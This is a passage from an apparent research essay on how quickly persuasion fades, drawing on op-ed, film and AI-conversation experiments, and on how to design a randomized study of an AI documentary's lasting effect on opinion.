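| Fox News: general attitude, toward the clip's view | 0.18 | 0.10 | 55% |

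The four shares average 54%, close to what Coppock found after ten days, but only the first of the four later effects is statistically significant. The same-day effects also seem to cover everyone in the first survey, while the later effects cover only the 54% who returned, so the shares reflect both fading and a change in who answered.

The experiments with text are even noisier. After people read articles about the same companies, MSNBC's effect on the number of companies rose from 0.17 to 0.24 in a week, while Fox's fell from 0.21 to about zero. In an earlier experiment on legalizing marijuana, the effect of one Fox article rose from 0.14 to 0.22 over two weeks. The margins of error overlap widely, and people had chosen another article to read between the two measurements, so this rise may not be a sleeper effect, though it looks like one.

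Baum and colleagues conclude that a short article or clip can still affect opinions a week later. The data support this for some messages, but are too imprecise to show how much of a typical effect remains. Baum and colleagues also cite studies of campaign advertising, crime reporting and fact-checks in which effects faded quickly, and suggest this happens when people keep running into conflicting information.

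### Conversations after ten months

The longest follow-up in a randomized experiment of this kind comes from a study of conversations, not films. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British adults discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was human.

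In September 2026, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated the same proposals again. This was five to ten months after the conversations, and ten months for most participants.

| Persuader | Effect right after, in points out of 100 | Effect at the follow-up (95% confidence interval) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (-1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

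Both same-day effects come from the people who came back, so attrition doesn't distort the shares as it may in the news clip experiments. The researchers' registered plan did not include the follow-up, but they had little room to choose a convenient measure because they asked the original questions again.

The effect of the 14-minute AI chat was still distinguishable from zero after ten months. This suggests that the original effect was not purely a demand effect, since people were unlikely to remember what a researcher had wanted. The human persuaders' effect may have vanished, but the interval also includes 1.9 points, or 26% of the original effect, so the results don't show that human persuasion fades faster than AI persuasion.

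Unusually, the researchers also measured whether people gave money, in another experiment where an AI or a canvasser asked them to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations that day by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When the same people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

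*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a side test with a shorter follow-up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or emphasized the benefits. The positive version made people's views more favorable by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 60% of its original size.

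### The shape of the decay curve

These results give very different answers to how fast persuasion fades, if it fades at a constant rate. Exponential decay means that an effect loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time, and its half-life is the time it takes to halve:

half-life = time elapsed ÷ log₂(first effect ÷ later effect)

The effect of the AI conversations fell from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months, which implies a half-life of about 3.6 months. The confidence interval for the later effect would allow a half-life from two to five months.

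About half the effect in Coppock's experiments was left after ten days, so the half-life is about ten days. Ten months is about thirty half-lives, which would leave roughly a billionth of the original effect. But a half-life of 3.6 months would leave 94% after ten days, about twice what he found.

The effects of AI conversations might last longer than those of short texts. But the effect also didn't fade at a constant rate within the op-ed experiment, where the people and the messages stayed the same. If it had kept shrinking as fast as it did in the first ten days, 14% would have been left after thirty days, instead of the 50% that remained.

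A fast early loss followed by a slow one fits much better. In an example invented to match the experiments, 45% of an effect has a half-life of two days and the other 55% has a half-life of five months.

| Time since the message | Constant half-life of 10 days | Constant half-life of 3.6 months | Fast and slow parts combined | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50% | 94% | 54% | 52% (op-eds) |
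| 3 weeks | 23% | 88% | 50% | 60% (chats about social media) |
| 30 days | 13% | 83% | 48% | 50% (op-eds) |
| 10 months | 0% | 15% | 14% | 14% (AI conversations) |

The good fit is weak evidence for these numbers, because the curve has three adjustable values and was fitted to only four observations. The observations also come from Americans reading op-eds, Americans chatting about social media and British people discussing policy with an AI. Nobody has surveyed the same group after ten days, thirty days and ten months. The curve also can't show whether the remaining 14% would keep shrinking after ten months or last for years.

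Some results don't fit the curve. Tappin and Hewitt found that only about half the effect of party cues was left after three days, rather than the 70% the curve would give. The children who saw *Son of the Gods* kept about 60% of the change after 19 months, rather than 4%, though that study had no comparison group.

Some of the fast early fading may be a demand effect that vanishes as soon as people leave the survey. Some may come from the initial weight people give a new argument, which Coppock thinks settles within days. Differences between people could also make the average effect fade quickly and then slowly. If half of a film's viewers forget it within a week and the other half remember it for a year, the average follows this pattern even though each person's change fades at a constant rate.

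If an AI documentary's effect followed the combined curve, a 10-point rise in concern at the end of March 2026 would have fallen to about 5 points a month later and 2 points by the November elections. This is a rough guess. A feature film is much longer than an op-ed and may leave a stronger memory, but its viewers spend those months hearing other people's views on AI.

### Do stories fade more slowly?

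*The AI Doc* tells its director's story, and people may remember a story better than an argument. Pooled results suggest that the effects of stories may fade only slightly. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized experiments on films, television series and radio dramas. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories had an average effect of 0.268 standard deviations immediately afterward and 0.199 between a week and two years later. The later effect was about three-quarters as large, and the difference was not statistically significant.

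The two averages do not give a persistence ratio, because they come largely from different studies. More than half of the studies measured outcomes only right after the story. Suppose one team tests a ten-minute clip and finds an effect of 0.27 on the day. Another team tests a radio drama that ran for months and finds an effect of 0.20 half a year after it ended. Comparing the two suggests that a quarter of the effect disappears. But the drama's effect may have been 0.60 on the day it ended, in which case two-thirds of it disappeared. The clip's effect may also have disappeared, but the first team did not measure it again.

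Differences between studies can also exaggerate decay. In the pooled data, the average effect was 0.112 in field experiments and 0.322 in laboratory experiments. If researchers follow people up mostly in the field, the later average will be lower even if nothing fades. Rahmani and colleagues point out this problem and say that studies that measured the same people both times provide better evidence. Almost all of those studies found a decline, although some effects lasted more than a year.

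Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that measured effects immediately and again, on average, about two months later. Stories were more persuasive than messages that weren't stories by 0.14 standard deviations right away and 0.16 at the later survey.

These figures measure how much larger the effect of stories was than that of other messages, and this gap can stay the same while both effects shrink. In a made-up example, a story's effect falls from 0.40 to 0.22 and a factual message's effect falls from 0.26 to 0.06. The gap goes from 0.14 to 0.16, although the story's own effect has nearly halved. If the gap really held steady while both effects shrank, stories kept a larger share of their effect. Oschatz and Marker instead interpret the steady gap as a sign that both kinds of message fade at the same rate, but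 if both had lost half their effect, the gap would have halved too.

It is uncertain whether the advantage of stories held steady over time. The paper reports that the advantage was 0.002 standard deviations smaller in studies with longer delays. It treats this as close to zero, but if the figure is per day, as the description implies, stories would lose 0.12 standard deviations, most of their advantage, over two months. Nearly all the studies were about health, and Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for stories in their own comparison. There is little basis for expecting a documentary's effect to last longer because it tells a story.

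### Does repeated exposure add up?

Viewers who sign up for a film's campaign, or who keep reading about AI, will hear its arguments again. In the marijuana experiment, Baum and colleagues tested whether a second exposure adds to the first by having some people read a partisan article twice, a week apart. They found no sign that it did, but the result provides almost no evidence either way. No combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and the interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from about -5 to 6 times the effect of one.

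They calculated that a simplified experiment would need at least 11,028 people to detect the second article's contribution, even if it worked as well as the first, so they consider the question effectively unanswerable by experiment. That is too pessimistic for stronger messages. Their calculation assumes a first effect of 0.139 standard deviations, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An effect of 0.36 would require about 1,600 people, so the experiment would be feasible for a film that moves opinion that much.

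Velez and colleagues tested many small exposures in ordinary life. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some of them to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, this version brought up the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. At the end, a group that had used the normal version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

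The eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a $1,500 monthly payment. Researchers repeated one of the questions to everyone every week, and the covert effect did not grow over time.

Forty percent of the people with the covert chatbot never encountered the subject, and those who did usually got a short passage in a conversation about something else, so this is not a good test of many strong exposures. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. Those with more predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were not more persuaded.

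The effect may have faded between mentions. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening within the last week, and 0.034 for everyone. Velez and colleagues warn against treating these as causal effects, since people's own behavior determined which group they were in. But the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of each mention wore off before the next one came.

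A passing headline about AI months after a documentary may therefore do little to maintain the film's effect. But reminding someone whom the film has already convinced could work better than making a first argument to someone who disagrees, as the chatbot had to. A campaign might also get more for its money from one long discussion soon after the film, or shortly before a vote, than from weeks of brief messages, though the effect of that discussion would fade too.

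## How to measure a lasting effect of an AI documentary

Researchers could measure how long an AI documentary's effect lasts by randomly assigning people to watch it or a placebo film and then surveying both groups for nine months. In *Moving Pictures*, Adkins and Castle describe a small experiment of this kind with Hollywood films in early 2011. They told 268 students that the study was about the movie rating system and showed each student one of three films. In *The Rainmaker*, an insurance company refuses to pay for a young man's bone marrow transplant. *As Good as It Gets* touches on health care briefly, and *That Thing You Do!*, about a rock band, was the placebo film. The students answered questions on health policy, mixed with questions on other subjects, two weeks before the film, right after it and two weeks later. The last survey reached 252 students, or 94%.

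Students who saw *The Rainmaker* became more favorable to a new agency to oversee insurers than the placebo group did, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Two weeks later the difference was 0.33, a persistence ratio of 78%. Each group had only about 90 students, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. The film did not measurably change support for government-run health care, which the political parties had been fighting over for two years. A survey about an AI film should therefore ask about specific, little-debated proposals as well as broad ones.

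### Recruiting, watching and asking again

The researchers would invite adults from the general public to a study of documentaries. The invitation would not mention AI, because that would attract people who already worry about it. The researchers would exclude anyone who had already seen the AI film. Everyone would agree to watch whichever film they were assigned before learning which one it was. Otherwise, people who dislike AI as a subject would drop out of only the group assigned the AI film, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

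The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of the films, which removes self-selection bias. The placebo film should be a documentary of similar length and quality, and both groups should get the same payment. The researchers would use a short quiz to check that people watched, but they should keep those who fail it in the analysis, because dropping them could leave different kinds of people in each group.

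| Survey | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before the film | Each person's starting point, far enough from the film that few people connect the two |
| Right after | The first effect, which the persistence ratio needs |
| Two weeks after | The fast early loss, including most of any demand effect |
| Three months after | Whether the effect has leveled off |
| Nine months after | Whether anything is left by the time of a distant vote |

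The later surveys should look unrelated to the film, as in Mathur and colleagues' trials on meat, so that people are unlikely to give the answers they think the researchers want. For some of his follow-ups, Coppock also randomly varied whether the answer options ran across or down the screen, in case people were repeating answers they remembered. The layout made almost no difference.

### Questions for six kinds of effect

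| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Eight factual questions that the film answers |
| Probability | The chance, from 0 to 100, that AI will cause human extinction this century |
| Concern | Worry about AI and several other dangers, each from 0 to 10 |
| Priority | The two most important problems facing the country, with no list to choose from |
| Policy support | Several specific proposals, such as safety tests before release |
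| Behavior | A chance to sign a real petition or give away part of a bonus |

A film can change viewers' support for a policy without changing what they know about the issue or how important they think it is. Albertson and Lawrence (2009), in *After the Credits Roll*, studied a five-part public television documentary from 1998 in which the journalist Bill Moyers argued for treating addicts instead of imprisoning them. Between 10 and 28 days after the last part, viewers were more supportive of public spending on treatment, but they did no better on an eight-question test and did not consider addiction a more important problem. Yet 70% to 81% of the people who watched each part said they had learned some or a lot from it, so the documentary would have looked successful in a survey that only asked viewers whether they had learned something.

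Behavior also needs its own test because what changes attitudes most may not be what prompts the most action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions, and counted only people who went to a separate website and completed the form. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Conversations packed with information were among the most effective at changing attitudes but produced the fewest signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A documentary could similarly persuade skeptics who never act and prompt believers to act without changing their opinions.

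The researchers should name one main measure before they start. With six measures at four surveys after the film, they would run 24 tests, and about one of them would be statistically significant by chance even if the film did nothing.

### How many people the study needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offers a rule of thumb that is easy to remember:

people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

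The rule gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Replacing 16 with 21 raises that chance to 90%. The rule can also be rearranged to give the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect, which is 4 ÷ √(people per group). With 90 people per group, that is 0.42 standard deviations, well above the average effect of 0.27 that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories.

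Suppose an AI documentary has an effect of 0.20 standard deviations on the day people watch it. The table shows how many people have to answer a later survey, and how many the researchers have to recruit if 40% drop out. Baum and colleagues lost about that share over two weeks.

| Effect left at the later survey | Answers needed per group | Recruits needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (all of it) | 400 | 670 |
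| 0.10 (half) | 1,600 | 2,670 |
| 0.03 (15%) | 17,800 | 29,600 |

The effect in the last row is close to what remained of the AI conversations' effect after ten months, so a study designed to detect the same-day effect would almost certainly miss a documentary effect that had faded as much.

Measuring how much of an effect is left is also harder than detecting it. With 1,600 answers per group, an effect of 0.10 has a margin of error of about 0.07. Even if the researchers knew that the first effect was exactly 0.20, they could say only that between 15% and 85% of it remained. Showing that the effect had shrunk from 0.20 to 0.10 would also take about 1,600 people per group, if people's answers to the two surveys correlate at about 0.5.

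A study can need fewer people if it asks them several questions before and after the film and combines the answers into an index. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows that using people's earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. In the paper's study of door-to-door conversations about abortion, the correlation averaged 0.5 for single questions and was 0.9 for an index. For an effect of 0.10, this would cut the 1,600 answers per group to 1,200 with a single question and to about 300 with the index. The correlation would probably be lower for AI, since many people have thought about it less than about abortion, and lower still after nine months.

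### When people drop out

Recruiting extra people restores the precision lost to attrition but doesn't reduce bias. Broockman and colleagues give the example of campaign calls for Hillary Clinton that discourage Donald Trump's supporters from answering later surveys. The remaining respondents would then look more favorable to Clinton even if the calls persuaded nobody. Similarly, viewers annoyed by an AI film may ignore the next survey invitation. The baseline survey helps detect this by showing whether the people who dropped out of each group had different opinions to begin with.

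Researchers can also calculate how bad the bias could be. They fill in every missing answer in one group with the lowest possible score and every missing answer in the other with the highest, and then do the reverse. The true effect for the whole sample must lie between the two results, apart from sampling error. The distance between them is

width = length of the scale × (share missing in one group + share missing in the other)

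Coppock's software package *attrition* applies a method he published with Gerber, Green and Kern in 2017. Its documentation includes an example from an experiment on political polarization, in which 536 of 1,980 people did not answer the second survey. On a scale from 0 to 6, the effect could be anywhere from -1.54 to 1.71. A larger sample would hardly have narrowed this range, which is wide because of the missing answers.

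The researchers picked 100 of the missing people at random and offered them $4 to answer, up from the original $1. Of these, 72 answered. Because the 100 were chosen at random, they could represent the rest of the missing people, and only the 28% who refused twice still needed worst-case scores. The range narrowed to between -0.34 and 0.57, which is still wide for a film with a small effect, but the follow-up payments came to only a few hundred dollars.

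A less cautious method needs only the difference between the groups' response rates. Suppose 60% of the placebo group and 54% of the film group answer after nine months. If the film can only have discouraged people from answering, then 10% of the placebo group's respondents would not have answered had they seen it. Researchers remove the 10% of placebo respondents with the highest scores and recalculate the effect, then do the same with the lowest 10% instead. With normally distributed answers, the first step raises the estimate by about 0.2 standard deviations and the second lowers it by the same amount, so an apparent effect of 0.10 could be anything from -0.10 to 0.30. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2025) describes a version that uses baseline answers to narrow the range and allows for a film that makes some people more likely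 to answer and others less. The gap in response rates matters far more here than the overall rate, so it is worth spending money to keep both groups equally willing to answer the follow-up survey.

### When the survey changes the answers

Taking one survey can change how people answer the next. *Research participation effects* cites the psychologist Richard Solomon's point that collecting data once can bias what researchers conclude from data they collect later. Someone asked to estimate the chance of extinction from AI may start paying attention to news about it, and someone who fails a quiz on how companies train AI systems may look up the answers.

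The evidence suggests that taking repeated surveys mainly affects people's answers to knowledge questions. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* compared 981 experienced survey participants with 2,809 new ones on nine questions and found differences only on the knowledge questions. Pew Research Center found no sign that repeated interviews had biased its panel's answers on news, partisanship or voting, although joining the panel slightly raised voter registration. A film study could therefore change its quiz questions from one survey to the next.

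People may also stick to an earlier answer because they remember it. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some participants in a German panel could recall their answers from the previous survey. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six short experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 people in all. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the measured effect was smaller when people had already answered a version of the question, typically by about a fifth. They still recommend asking beforehand in most cases, because the gain in precision outweighs the reduction in the measured effect. In a film study, the baseline survey would come two weeks earlier, so the first answer should have less influence on later ones.

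Both groups answer the same surveys, so comparing them cancels out most of the effect of being surveyed. The questions could still change how people react to the film, for example by making viewers rehearse its arguments that day. To check for this, the researchers could have a random quarter of each group skip the survey right after the film. With 1,600 people per group, this check would reliably detect only large distortions, of about 0.23 standard deviations or more.

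### When the news intervenes

Nine months is long enough for events to change what people think about AI. Random assignment ensures that both groups live through the same news, but the film's effect may still look different afterwards. In this invented example, AI models break into real companies' systems between the second and third follow-up.

| Invented data: average concern, 0 to 100 | AI film | Placebo film | Treatment effect |
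|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, before the break-ins | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Nine months, if the news swamps the film | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Nine months, if the news revives the film's effect | 75 | 65 | 10 |

In the middle row, the news has persuaded everyone of what the film argued. In the last row, people who saw the film understood better what the break-ins meant. A study with a single starting date can't distinguish either pattern from the effect of elapsed time, because everyone takes the nine-month survey after the same news. The researchers could instead show the films to half the participants in January and the other half in April. A break-in in June would then come five months after the film for the first half and two months after it for the second. If the effect jumped in both halves in June, the news would be a more likely cause than elapsed time.

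Researchers could spread each round of follow-up interviews over several weeks and assign the interview dates at random. If a major event happened during those weeks, people interviewed before it would be a comparison group for those interviewed after it.

Researchers should not limit the analysis to participants who say afterwards that they followed the news. The film may have led some people to follow it, so the news followers in the two groups would no longer be comparable. At the end of the last survey, researchers should also ask the placebo group whether they have since seen the AI film on a streaming service. If 10% have, and it affected them as much as it affected the treatment group, the measured effect would be a tenth too small.

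### Watching at home

People who watch a film in a study may pay more attention than they would at home. One alternative is an encouragement design, in which researchers ask a randomly chosen group to watch at home and don't ask the others. In the Moyers study, 48% of the people who were asked reported watching (244 of 510), compared with 13% of those who were not asked (74 of 579). Encouragement therefore raised reported viewing by 35 percentage points.

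Because people still chose whether to watch, Albertson and Lawrence compared everyone they had asked with everyone they had not, and divided:

effect of watching = difference between the groups ÷ difference in the share who watched

If the encouraged group ends up 3.5 points more supportive of a policy, watching raised support by 3.5 ÷ 0.35 = 10 points. This is the effect on people who watched only because they were asked. It may differ for enthusiasts who would have watched anyway and for people who would refuse.

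The method also requires that the request affect opinions only through watching. Being asked to watch a film about AI might make someone read about AI instead. People may also falsely report watching. If the true rise in viewing in the example was only 25 points, the effect would be 14 points.

The biggest drawback is the sample size required. An effect of 0.20 among those who watch becomes 0.07 across everyone encouraged to watch, and detecting that takes about 3,270 people per group instead of 400, or eight times as many. If the effect had faded by half, the study would need about 13,000 answers per group.

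Paying people to watch and checking that they do can raise viewing a lot. In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks, as they explain in an interview by Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They chose the paid group at random from people who had already agreed to watch for money, and used surprise quizzes to check that the group was watching. On average, the group answered 12.4 of 15 quiz questions correctly. The comparison group wasn't paid to watch anything, so some of the difference between the groups could in principle come from the money.

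A better design would invite both groups to watch an unnamed documentary at home and reveal which one only when they press play. Researchers could then follow only the people in each group who pressed play. If 35% did, detecting an effect of 0.20 would require inviting about 1,140 people per group but surveying only 400 of them. The analysis would have to include anyone who quit on seeing the title.

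### Cities, matched viewers and polls

A distributor could randomly choose which cities get a film first. This would capture the effect of viewers talking to their neighbors, which an experiment on individuals misses. But if the film had a 10-point effect on the 5% of adults who saw it, the citywide rise would be only half a point, and detecting it would take surveying about 160,000 people in each group of cities. The true number is higher because people in the same city share newspapers and politicians, so their opinions move together. The comparison also ends when the film reaches the remaining cities, and a distributor is unlikely to hold it back for nine months. It is too late to do this for *The AI Doc*, which anyone can stream. The design works better with records of behavior than with surveys, because offices that receive petitions or donations often have each person's zip code, as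 Carbonfund did in Jacobsen's study.

It is cheaper to follow people who chose to see the film and match them with similar non-viewers, but researchers can match only on what they measured. Two people of the same age, party and level of concern may still differ because one has just started a job at a technology company, which may also be why he bought a ticket. Researchers should also survey people's opinions before the film comes out, but at that point they don't know who will go. A panel of 10,000 adults would have included only about four people who saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema.

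Repeated national polls cannot separate a film's effect from the effect of the news. They also need about 40,000 people in each poll to detect a one-point change, or about 80,000 answers across two polls. Broockman and colleagues arrive at the same total for an experiment to detect a one-point difference.

### What a small campaign can find out

At $15 an hour for two hours of viewing and about $5 per survey response, the full study with 2,670 recruits per group would cost at most $295,000 in payments. A campaign could instead recruit 400 people per group and stop after the two-week survey, for about $36,000. If 320 people per group came back, the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.19 standard deviations using a single question with a correlation of 0.5, or about 0.10 using an index with a correlation of 0.9. With the index, it could therefore detect whether half of an initial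 effect of 0.20 remained after two weeks.

A campaign that already runs screenings has a cheaper option. It could randomly invite half of the people who sign up to a screening now and the other half to one three months later, then survey everyone just before the second screening. This would give the campaign a comparison group for little more than the price of the survey, but the results would apply only to people interested enough to sign up, and some of those on the waiting list would watch the film elsewhere.

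Neither study would show that a film changed minds permanently, and the first could not support any claim about the next election. A campaign should not report the share of viewers who say the film changed their view, or use view counts as a measure of persuasion. If its three-month survey of 200 people per group finds no significant difference, the campaign should not announce that the effect has worn off, because a survey of that size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations.
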